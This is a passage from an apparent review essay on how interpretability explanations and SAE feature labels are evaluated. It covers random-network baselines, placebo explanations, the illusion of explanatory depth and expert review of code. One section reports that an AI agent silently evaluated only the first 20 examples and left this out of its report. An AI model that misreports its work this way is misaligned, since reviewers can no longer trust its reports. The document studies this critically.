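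They drew 100 features at random from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the labels. The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for fuzzing, which is the probability that the scoring model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. Only the control fell close to 0.5. In the smallest model the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use these scores on large models. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much data and got similar results. They also deliberately made some SAEs far too small to rebuild the activations accurately, and the labels still scored about as high.

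An untrained network can score this well because a word such as "small" enters it as the same list of numbers every time, and the random layers scramble that list but don't erase it. An SAE can then find a direction for "small", and a label that mentions the word will predict the activations. The control gives "small" a new list of numbers each time it occurs, which breaks the link between the word and the activations.

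So these labels may be true, since a feature in an untrained network may respond to "small". But a high score is not a sign that the network has learned a concept.

Heap and colleagues print nine sample features from random networks, and each responds to one word or word fragment across its top three examples. The feature for "small" received a label about adjectives describing size. That label would get full marks in the usual crowd study because it fits every example shown. Another feature responds to "Stark", as in Starkville, Mississippi, and Tony Stark, but its label is about people or entities with authority over something. A third responds to the fragment "lat", and its label begins "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which fits nearly any English text.

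To capture what the scores missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If *p* is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose from early to later layers, while in random networks it tended to stay low. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different words and still matched their labels well, and averaging over all the features hides this group.

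Heap and colleagues tested one family of models, one dataset and one labelling model. They say explicitly that SAEs may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones, and claim only that a high average score doesn't show that they do. The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title refers to a problem with the metrics instead.

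Interpretability researchers mostly accepted the result and disputed how much it mattered. *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion, compares the finding to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. One commenter attributed the similar scores to single-word features, which are the easiest kind for a language model to label. Another would "strongly bet" that features from random networks are much worse on inspection. Commenters also pointed out that the Anthropic team had trained SAEs on a network with shuffled weights in 2023.

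I think the explanation is right, and the sample features support it. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because two of the three sample features from the trained network are nearly as narrow, with top examples centred on "Security" and "Development". If many features in trained networks are this simple, the average score mostly measures how well a language model can spot a repeated word.

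In the 2023 experiment, the shuffled network already had a higher median score than the trained one when the scoring model had to predict activations. The trained network did better on the test of what a feature makes the model write next, with a median of 0.74 against 0.5, the level of guessing, for the shuffled network. Heap and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where automatic scores separated a trained network from a random one, but that holds only for the second test.

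### Random features in a trained network

Heap and colleagues trained the SAE on a randomised network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept a trained network and prevented parts of the SAE from learning.

They began with artificial data, so they knew the true features. They made up 3,200 feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combined about 20 at a time to produce activations. Then they trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the true features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the others found 7% to 9%,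 mainly the most common ones. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the true features.

The right answer is unknown for a real model, so the team compared trained SAEs with three baselines whose training was restricted. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds a direction for each feature. The first baseline had fixed, random decoder directions. In the second, each direction could turn at most 37 degrees from its random start. The third had a random encoder, and training changed only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

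Two of the three tests considered here for one type of SAE on the model Gemma 2 2B are a concept test and an editing test. In the concept test, a simple classifier has to recognise a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single feature. The editing test measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Concept test | Editing test |
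|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that the baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline matches them on every test, and the paper's headline comparison takes its concept score from one baseline and its editing score from another. Across all the models and SAE types in their tables, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on the concept test and 20 of 30 on the editing test. Still, the gaps are small for SAEs whose features are partly random.

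They also scored labels for 200 features of each SAE. GPT-4o-mini read each label and judged which of 100 texts activated the feature (half did). The average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their random start.

I don't think this comparison discredits the labels. A label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder in that baseline was free to learn. The random encoder is the fairer test because it sets each feature's activation pattern at random. With it, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the label score did fall when the activation patterns were meaningless. But 30% is still a lot of convincing labels for random patterns.

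The study's only human raters were the researchers, who looked briefly at the best-scoring features. They present the study as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and other SAE researchers have reached similar conclusions using other methods. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, from which Korznikov and colleagues took their concept test. Two of SAEBench's other measures failed so badly that Chanin advises against using them.

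### Explanations with no information in them

Outside mechanistic interpretability, researchers have tested people directly with placebo explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content. The idea comes from a social psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues. When someone asked to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make copies", 93% of people agreed, compared with 94% when the person gave a real reason and 60% when they gave none.

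Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this with a mock-up diet app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people with an IT background used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but it always recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations. Another ten saw placebos, such as a request for age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten saw real explanations, which mentioned calorie needs and how certain the system was.

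| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebo | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Said the app's explanations made it more understandable | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, which matters most for anyone who relies on ratings, more people felt they understood the algorithm after reading nothing about it than after reading a real explanation. The difference was two people, which could easily be chance.

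The groups were too small to show that placebos work as well as real explanations. Six people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm after real explanations, compared with three after placebos. The salad result is even weaker, at four against none among 20 people (p ≈ 0.09). The placebo text also told people that the recommended meal would give them the best result, which the group without explanations never read. This claim about quality could have swayed people even without the empty reason attached to it.

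Placebo explanations don't persuade everyone, and a bad explanation can make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw AI predictions with "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. Fewer people in this group followed the AI than in the group that saw no explanation. Unlike an empty explanation, a bogus one makes a claim that users can dispute.

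These studies measured trust in an app, and comparing a label with examples is a more demanding task. But automatic labelling does produce nearly empty labels, such as "lat", and a rater who sees only activating texts has little reason to reject them.

### What a rating study should include

Three kinds of meaningless item would give a rating study its null baseline. Each catches a different problem.

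| Item | What it means if raters accept it |
|---|---|
| A real unit with another unit's label | The labels are vague, or the raters accept anything well written |
| A random direction, or a feature from an SAE with a random encoder | The raters see patterns in examples that share something by chance |
| A feature from an untrained network | The rating reflects patterns in the text, not what the network learned |

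The researchers should mix these items in with the real ones without telling the raters which are which, since raters will look harder for faults in an item they know is meaningless. Features from untrained networks can have accurate labels, such as "the word 'small'", which raters should accept, so the study also has to record how simple each accepted feature is. It also needs enough meaningless items to estimate how often raters accept them. Even if raters reject all of 30 such items, the true acceptance rate could be nearly 10%.

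None of the human studies of labels described so far included all three. The Anthropic study from 2023 came closest, because the team also scored features from the shuffled network by hand. Some of these got 0, and the rest scored lower than features from the trained network. Human judgement did better here than the automatic activation score, which had favoured the shuffled network. But part of this advantage came from the rubric's points for a feature's effect on the output, because features in a shuffled network have no sensible effect.

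The later studies of Gated and JumpReLU SAEs used only features from trained models. *SAEExplainer* compared its annotators with guessing, which doesn't show whether an untrained network would have done as well. Paulo and colleagues used random labels and a randomly initialised SAE as controls for their automatic scores. In user research, Eiband and colleagues recommend a placebo explanation as a standard comparison. Ooge, Kato and Verbert included one in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, an experiment with 37 adolescents on a mathematics platform.

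## Why do people find weak explanations satisfying?

People tend to overrate how well they understand a mechanism and to give explanations credit for scientific detail that explains nothing. Psychologists have studied both tendencies for years, almost always with zippers, lizards and brain scans rather than neural networks. Many experiments have found that people overrate their understanding, but the usual account of why they do so is now in doubt. The effect of empty detail is small on average, and the version of it closest to mechanistic explanations recently failed to replicate.

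### Rate, explain, rate again

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested whether people understand everyday devices as well as they think they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants studied examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to learn how to use a seven-point scale. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, and then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

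People rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain them. Someone might start with a 5 for zippers, write that the slider locks the teeth together, find that they can't say how, and lower the rating to 3. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. A general tendency for people to overrate their knowledge would not explain this difference.

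One proposed reason is that people confuse knowing the names of parts with knowing how the parts work together. A cyclist who can point to the chain, pedals and gears feels they understand the bicycle. Another is that explanations of mechanisms have no obvious end point. People know when they have recalled the capital of France, but they can always explain a zipper in more detail, so they find it hard to notice how early they stopped. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may mistake knowing what a device is for, or how to operate it, for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour.

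Someone reading a feature label could plausibly have any of these three confusions. The label "medicine doses" names a part and roughly describes what it responds to, but doesn't explain how the network computes that response or uses it.

### Explaining a zipper lowers ratings for snow

The usual account is that explaining something exposes the gaps in a person's knowledge of it. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. Each participant rated six items, explained one, and then rated all six again, including the five they had not explained. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item. The table shows how far the average rating fell on the seven-point scale.

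| Experiment | Item they explained | Items they did not explain | Copied a text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people, devices) | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| 2 (327 people, devices) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 (264 people, mixed topics) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People learn nothing about how snow forms by failing to explain a zipper, yet their ratings of how well they understood unrelated items fell at least as much as their ratings for the item they had tried to explain. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers rated their understanding of speedometers higher afterwards and their understanding of everything else lower. People who explained snow showed the same pattern, which gaps in knowledge of one specific item can't explain.

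Meyers and colleagues consider two replacement explanations. People may hold a separate illusion about each topic, and failing to explain one topic may lower their confidence about all of them. Or people may be overconfident in general, with no special illusion about mechanisms, and failing at any explanation may reduce that overconfidence. The experiments don't settle which is right. The general version fits poorly with the finding that the illusion is weaker for procedures and facts, but Meyers and colleagues note that other researchers have also found it for topics without much causal structure, such as how to administer a flat tax.

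In the second experiment, ratings also fell in the copying group, by about half as much as among people who explained something, so some of the drop comes just from being asked twice. For the item people had explained, the drop was 0.17 points larger than in the copying group, a difference that was only narrowly significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test (p = .046). The drop for the explained item was also small, between 0.11 and 0.20 standard deviations across the three experiments.

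People may still understand zippers less well than they think, but a drop in their self-ratings measures a change in confidence, not how wrong the first ratings were. A study of raters would need a group that rates twice without explaining, and a test with right and wrong answers. If explaining one thing makes people more modest about others, a short explanation task at the start of a session might make raters more careful with every label. Meyers and colleagues raise the general idea, but they expect the effect to be short-lived, and it may not extend to items that people first see after explaining.

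### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008 Deena Weisberg, Keil and others studied how people overrate other people's explanations, rather than their own understanding, using descriptions of 18 psychological findings. One was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation for this was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was that they make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants saw these explanations with an added claim that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. That claim doesn't explain why people make this mistake.

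The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, an effect researchers call the seductive allure of neuroscience. It did not raise experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

The versions with neuroscience were also longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. To separate the two effects, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) wrote short and long versions of the explanations with and without neuroscience in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*. Their abstract lists 322 participants for this study, but the groups in the method section add up to 381. The average ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3, were as follows.

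| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Good or circular | 0.58 and −0.13 | 0.71 |
| With or without neuroscience | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Long or short | 0.34 and 0.12 | 0.22 |

Length and neuroscience independently raised ratings by about the same amount. Both mattered much less than whether the explanation explained anything. Individual ratings varied a lot, with a standard deviation of almost 1.8, and the neuroscience effect was only about an eighth of that. The neuroscience effect also depended on the finding. For one of the four findings in the study, adding neuroscience slightly lowered the ratings, though not significantly.

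In the second study, 255 participants saw a good and a bad explanation side by side. They generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. A small average effect on ratings can therefore still change which explanation people choose. In the third study, with 159 participants, technical terms had no more effect than plain references to the brain, so the appeal isn't only due to jargon.

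### Why empty detail satisfies

The best account so far is Cruz and Lombrozo's *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, which reports nine experiments with 6,698 people in total. One topic was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was that crushing the candy can result in visible light. The jargon version added colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves, but no reason for the collisions.

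Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.68 points. It had no detectable effect on explanations that set out every step from cause to effect, and replacing plain words with jargon in those explanations lowered satisfaction by 0.39 points. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. In support of this, people rated circular explanations as having fewer gaps when they contained jargon. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also worked, so readers can't have learned anything from the terms.

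Jargon made writers seem more expert whether their explanations were circular or complete, but it made only the circular explanations more satisfying. This is evidence against the idea that jargon makes explanations more satisfying by making the writer seem expert.

The researchers then had people write their own explanations and rate the originals again. Satisfaction with circular explanations fell by 0.42 points if they contained jargon and rose by 0.13 if they didn't. The general loss of confidence that Meyers and colleagues describe would more likely have lowered both ratings. Trying to explain seems instead to have exposed a specific gap, perhaps because people were re-rating a text in front of them rather than their own knowledge. The first three experiments used only three topics, so it's less certain that effects of this size would appear with others.

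This would also explain the diet app result in the previous section, where most people felt they understood the algorithm after being given an explanation that contained no information.

### How large and how reliable is the effect?

*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) gives the most comprehensive estimate, combining 60 experiments with 13,088 participants. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by 0.25 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). An effect of this size means that if one random person rated an explanation with neuroscience and another rated the same explanation without it, the first would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the neuroscience had no effect.

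The true average is probably smaller, because Bennett and McLaughlin found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The results also varied widely, with a prediction interval (the range where a new study's effect would probably lie) of −0.22 to 0.72. Effects were larger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they judged how convincing something was or gave a verdict as mock jurors.

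Text had more influence than brain images. An early study found that a brain image makes a claim more credible, but several later attempts did not reproduce the finding. In one of these, *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people after failing to build on the early study.

Expertise helps people resist the appeal of neuroscience in explanations, as the 2008 study suggested. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people, ranging from those without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, and experts rated bad explanations lower when the explanations contained neuroscience. In a separate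 classroom exercise with 887 biology and biochemistry students, a good explanation scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, on a scale from −2 to 2.

People rated good explanations only a little higher than bad ones. In the online study, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, and some experts gave circular explanations a 2 or 3. The choice of topic affected ratings about as much as the explanation's quality did. An experiment with only a few topics can therefore easily give a misleading result, and so could a rating study with only a few features.

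### From brains to smaller parts in general

Neuroscience may appeal to people because it explains the mind in terms of something smaller and more basic. Mechanistic interpretability consists almost entirely of such reductive explanations. If people favour reductive detail whatever the subject, mentioning neurons, features or attention heads might make an account of a model more satisfying even where these details explain nothing.

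Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, looked for this preference in six sciences, from physics to social science. They wrote good and bad explanations of 24 findings, with and without irrelevant detail from the next more basic science. One finding was that male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are near. The good explanation was that they are defending territory, and the bad one was that such head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The versions with irrelevant detail added that aggressive behaviour is associated with high testosterone. The versions of each explanation differed in length by at most four words, and experts confirmed that the added detail explained nothing further.

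Among 259 participants, about half in each condition, the reductive detail raised ratings by 0.21 points on a scale from −3 to 3. Good explanations were rated 1.27 points higher than bad ones, a difference six times as large. In separate analyses of each science, the effect of the reductive detail was clearly significant only for psychology, at 0.43 points. Four other sciences showed weaker effects in the same direction, and in social science the detail lowered ratings.

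In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018), 82 people read about findings and chose methods for investigating them. They mostly chose methods from the same science as the finding or from the more basic science just below it. That suggests people look one level down for answers, but it isn't evidence of a mistake, since measuring hormones, for example, is a sensible way to study aggression.

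### The failed replications

Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, tried to reproduce the reductive effect in three preregistered experiments and did not find it. Their materials and procedures were similar or identical to the original ones, so different wording is unlikely to account for every failure. The samples may have differed more, since Hopkins and colleagues combined online workers with psychology undergraduates, while Wilson and colleagues ran all their experiments online. But the original effect on bad explanations was stronger among the online workers, so an online sample should have made the effect easier to find.

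Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues had earlier presented what appear to be the same three experiments at a conference, in *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes on Credibility* (2023). They found no difference between politicised and other topics, or between conservative and liberal participants. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the effect is weaker than people thought and may be changing over time.

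A fourth failed replication, from a collection of student replications, found no significant effect of reductive detail (p = .376), according to FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a replication database. It also found no significant effect of explanation quality (p = .062), which was much the larger effect in the original study. Because the replication missed the larger effect, it isn't good evidence about the smaller one and deserves less weight than the other three failures.

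Chance could explain some of these failures because the original evidence was weak. The 0.21-point effect had a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.42. Judging by that interval, an exact repeat with the same number of people would have had about a 54% chance of a significant result, even if the effect really was 0.21. An 80% chance would have required around 480 people. Three experiments with the original's power would all fail about one time in ten, or less often with larger samples. First estimates that only just reach significance also tend to be too high.

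This evidence suggests that irrelevant neuroscience has a small effect on how people without much expertise rate explanations of psychology, mainly when the explanation is circular. A general preference for reductive detail is now unproven. A safety reviewer shouldn't assume that people will believe an explanation just because it mentions a circuit.

### An illusion of understanding AI

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to an AI model that predicts whether borrowers will default. Forty people took part with a moderator present, and 107 crowd workers did so alone. They saw 16 loan requests at a time in a table, where SHAP values showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. They could also load new requests, or invent one and see its prediction.

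Participants rated their understanding on a seven-point scale after each stage. A 1 meant they could name the model's inputs, a 4 meant they knew which inputs mattered more, and a 7 meant they also knew the effect of particular values and how the inputs interact.

| Average self-rating | Moderated (40) | Crowd (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
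| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers had lowered their rating. Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings in the moderated group but not among the crowd workers, whose confidence held until they saw their test results. The crowd workers spent less time on every stage, exploring the explanations for 3.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.8 minutes in the moderated group.

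Out of eight questions about what the model would predict, the moderated group answered 2.85 correctly on average and the crowd workers 2.66, while guessing would give about 1.87. Participants had learned something about the model, but much less than their ratings implied.

Most of the crowd workers' overconfidence was there before they saw any explanation. After at most a few minutes with a table of predictions, their first ratings already averaged above 4, the level at which people think they know which inputs matter most. The explanations added only 0.42 points.

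Chromik and colleagues had no group that rated repeatedly without explaining or taking a test. Results from the copying groups of Meyers and colleagues suggest that repeated rating alone would lower ratings somewhat, though by far less than the 0.87 and 1.11 points that Chromik and colleagues found. A bigger problem is that the final drop came after people had learned their scores. It is reasonable to lower a self-rating after getting five out of eight questions wrong, and people would probably do so after many difficult tests. The moderated group's drop after writing is closer to the original illusion.

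Six participants also thought aloud. They often built a rule from one unusual case, for example that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another input, such as gender, also played a part. Some said they didn't know when they could generalise from an outlier. A rater who names a feature from its top 20 examples faces much the same difficulty.

### Would the same happen with neurons and circuits?

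None of these experiments asked people to judge an explanation of a neuron, a feature or a circuit. Chromik and colleagues came closest, but their explanations covered a model's inputs rather than its internal parts. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The findings on the illusion of explanatory depth, the allure of neuroscience and the effects of jargon therefore apply to mechanistic explanations only by analogy.

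The analogy is strongest where a label names something nobody has explained. Earlier experiments cited by Cruz and Lombrozo found that merely adding a made-up name for the phenomenon makes people like an explanation better. "The model writes the date correctly because its date feature is active" could satisfy a reader in the same way, although it may mean little more than that the model writes dates correctly. It would become a real explanation if someone showed what activates the feature and that switching it off makes the model get dates wrong.

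Weak explanations are less appealing to the people who rate SAE features, who are mostly researchers. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), by the team that ran the earlier studies of reductive explanations, tested 580 people with graduate training. Väth and colleagues report that these experts rated good explanations at 1.53 and bad ones at −0.66, a much wider gap than among the 259 participants in the earlier study.

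But that kind of expertise may not help much with a new feature. A neuroscientist's training includes what the frontal lobe does, so they can tell when a mention of it is irrelevant, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a feature that an SAE has just produced. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, also notes recent views that scientists' understanding may be patchy much as other people's is, and that science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on what others know. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that scientists share the illusion, although the experiments it relies on tested ordinary people.

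*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes how this reliance on others can lead people to mistake information they could easily look up, or get from an AI, for knowledge they already have. Language models now write most feature labels, so a researcher who can search thousands of them could well feel that they understand the network better than they do.

Researchers could easily test this directly by showing raters the same weak label with and without an irrelevant sentence about the feature's layer and the attention heads that feed it, then comparing the ratings. Half of the raters could then write down which new texts should activate the feature, and why, before rating the label again. Researchers could check these predictions against the feature's real activations to see which raters had understood it.

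## Do expert reviewers check more than the written account?

Expert reviewers usually don't check more than the written account. *The Story is Not the Science* says that conference reviewers may receive a paper's code but often lack the time or the computers to run it. It doesn't measure how often this happens, but the workload has grown. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. Experts do check more when asked to, and recent studies show what they then catch and miss.

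### Three experts with the code

*The Story is Not the Science* collected 30 pieces of mechanistic interpretability research, each with a written report and code. Ten were published projects by people, and AI agents produced the other 20. Ten of the AI projects were attempts to repeat a known result, and the other ten explored an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

Three of the paper's authors acted as the expert judges, with one judge per project. They ran the code themselves and filled in yes-or-no checklists on three topics:

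- **Coherence:** whether the conclusions match the recorded results, and whether the effects are large enough to matter.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, does what the report describes, and gives results within 5% of the original when someone repeats the work.
- **Generalisability:** whether the finding holds for at least one new model and one new input.

An AI evaluator built on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, filled in the same checklists. It repeated each experiment without seeing the report, so it could not copy the conclusions. The judges averaged 1 hour for a repeated result, 2.3 hours for an open question and 3.35 hours for a published project. The AI evaluator took under half an hour for the agents' projects and about an hour for the published ones.

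| Who found the failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Both the judge and the AI evaluator | 67 |
| Only the judge | 20 |
| Only the AI evaluator | 51 |

The judges found 87 of the 138 failures, or 63%, even though they had the code and a list of what to look for. Most of the failures they missed concerned reproducibility and generalisability, which take the longest to check.

In one project, an agent looked for the circuit that completes acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". It reported a score of 0.66 for how well its circuit worked, but the AI evaluator got 0.72 when it followed the written instructions. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and did not say so in its report. The human judge found nothing wrong. The shortcut did not raise the score, but a reader of the report could not have known how the agent got it.

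In a project on questions that a model can't answer, the judge noted only that the justification was insufficient. The AI evaluator found the reason, which was that switching off the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of switching off random parts, the project's null baseline.

The judges also raised at least one false alarm. One of them criticised an agent for switching to a different model without justification, but the code showed that it switched only after the first model failed to load. But a judge also noticed something the AI evaluator missed, which was that a neuron's reported score of +0.13 came from a single translation task rather than an average over all the tasks.

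The figure of 51 probably overstates how much experts miss. The AI evaluator examined each project three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, while the judge had one attempt. Some of the extra failures are also trivial. The evaluator and the judges agreed about whether the code repeated itself on only 30% to 40% of projects, mainly because the evaluator objected to copied blocks that the judges accepted. These disagreements, on about 20 projects, could account for up to 20 of the 51 failures, and copied code doesn't make a finding false. Averages in the paper's appendix imply about 137 failures found only by the AI, but this is so close to the total of 138 that the averages may include every failure.

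The judges also helped create the AI evaluator, and they rated its reports above 4.7 out of 5. Each project had one judge, so the study can't show whether a second expert would have caught what the first missed.

The most common failure was a lack of adequate error bars or statistical tests for the main results, which can be spotted without looking at the code. All 20 agent projects had this problem, as did four of the ten published projects. Evidently, some published work lacks things that a careful reader could have asked for after reading only the paper.

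The researchers also tried to measure what a reader loses by seeing only the report, but they used an AI as the reader. When the AI had only the report, or could read the code but not run it, its agreement with the judges fell from over 80% to about 45% on average. It erred mostly by failing too many items, so the result doesn't show that a persuasive report misleads reviewers. A person with only the report might well be too trusting, but the researchers didn't test this.

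### Published explanations as an answer key

A quicker way to judge a new explanation is to compare it with one that experts have already published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this for six circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They told an AI agent which parts belonged to each circuit, and it ran experiments to work out what each part did. A second model, GPT-5, then compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but when the researchers looked into the disagreements, they found the published descriptions were sometimes doubtful.

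One of the circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had described one of the circuit's attention heads, head 2.6 in the small model Pythia-160M, as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples from a large collection of general text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

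The label has some basis, because the head picks the previous token far more often than it would by choosing earlier tokens at random, except in very short texts. The original researchers were also describing the head's role in one kind of sentence, not in general text. But anyone who used the label to predict which token the head attends to most would be wrong more often than right.

A second case involved 40 heads in a larger model, LLaMA-7B. The model reads a list such as "The apple is in box C, the cat is in box D" and has to name the object in one of the boxes. In the published account, these heads are "value fetchers" that find the right object and copy it to the end of the text. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 examples. Only 12 of the 40 gave the right object the most attention in more than half of the examples. For five heads, the output pointed to a wrong object more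 than half of the time. The heads might still do the job as a group, but the label is misleading for many of them individually.

Both descriptions come from papers that reviewers had accepted at leading machine learning conferences. Finding the problems required examining the model itself, but it took only a few hundred examples and some standard tools.

Agreement with a published answer can also come from memory. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could list the heads in the "Mary and John" circuit of GPT-2 Small and describe their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, which did the matching, also recalled much of the circuit. To test whether the agent used its evidence, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy dropped substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was noise. The drop shows that the agent used the experiments,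 but its accuracy may have held up until then because it remembered the answer or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise. A human reviewer who knows the famous circuits could similarly accept a new account because it resembles one they remember.

### Swapping parts that should be interchangeable

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no answer key. Researchers often group the heads in a circuit by the job they supposedly do. If two heads in a group really do the same job, swapping them should make little difference to the model.

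An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it looks and another that determines what it copies from there. The researchers swap the first set between two heads, run the model on 40 examples and measure how much its predictions for the next token change. They then do the same with the second set and average the two results:

$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{\text{look}}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{\text{copy}}}\right)$$

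JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The distance *d* is therefore small for heads that can replace each other. A standard measure called the silhouette score then shows how well each head fits its group. If *a* is the head's average distance to the others in its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is

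$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the head clearly belongs in its group. A score of 0 means it would fit equally well in another, and a negative score means it would fit better there. The table shows the average scores for five of the circuits. The agent sorted the heads in each circuit 15 times.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | AI agent, average | AI agent, best run |
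|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John", GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| "Mary and John", Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

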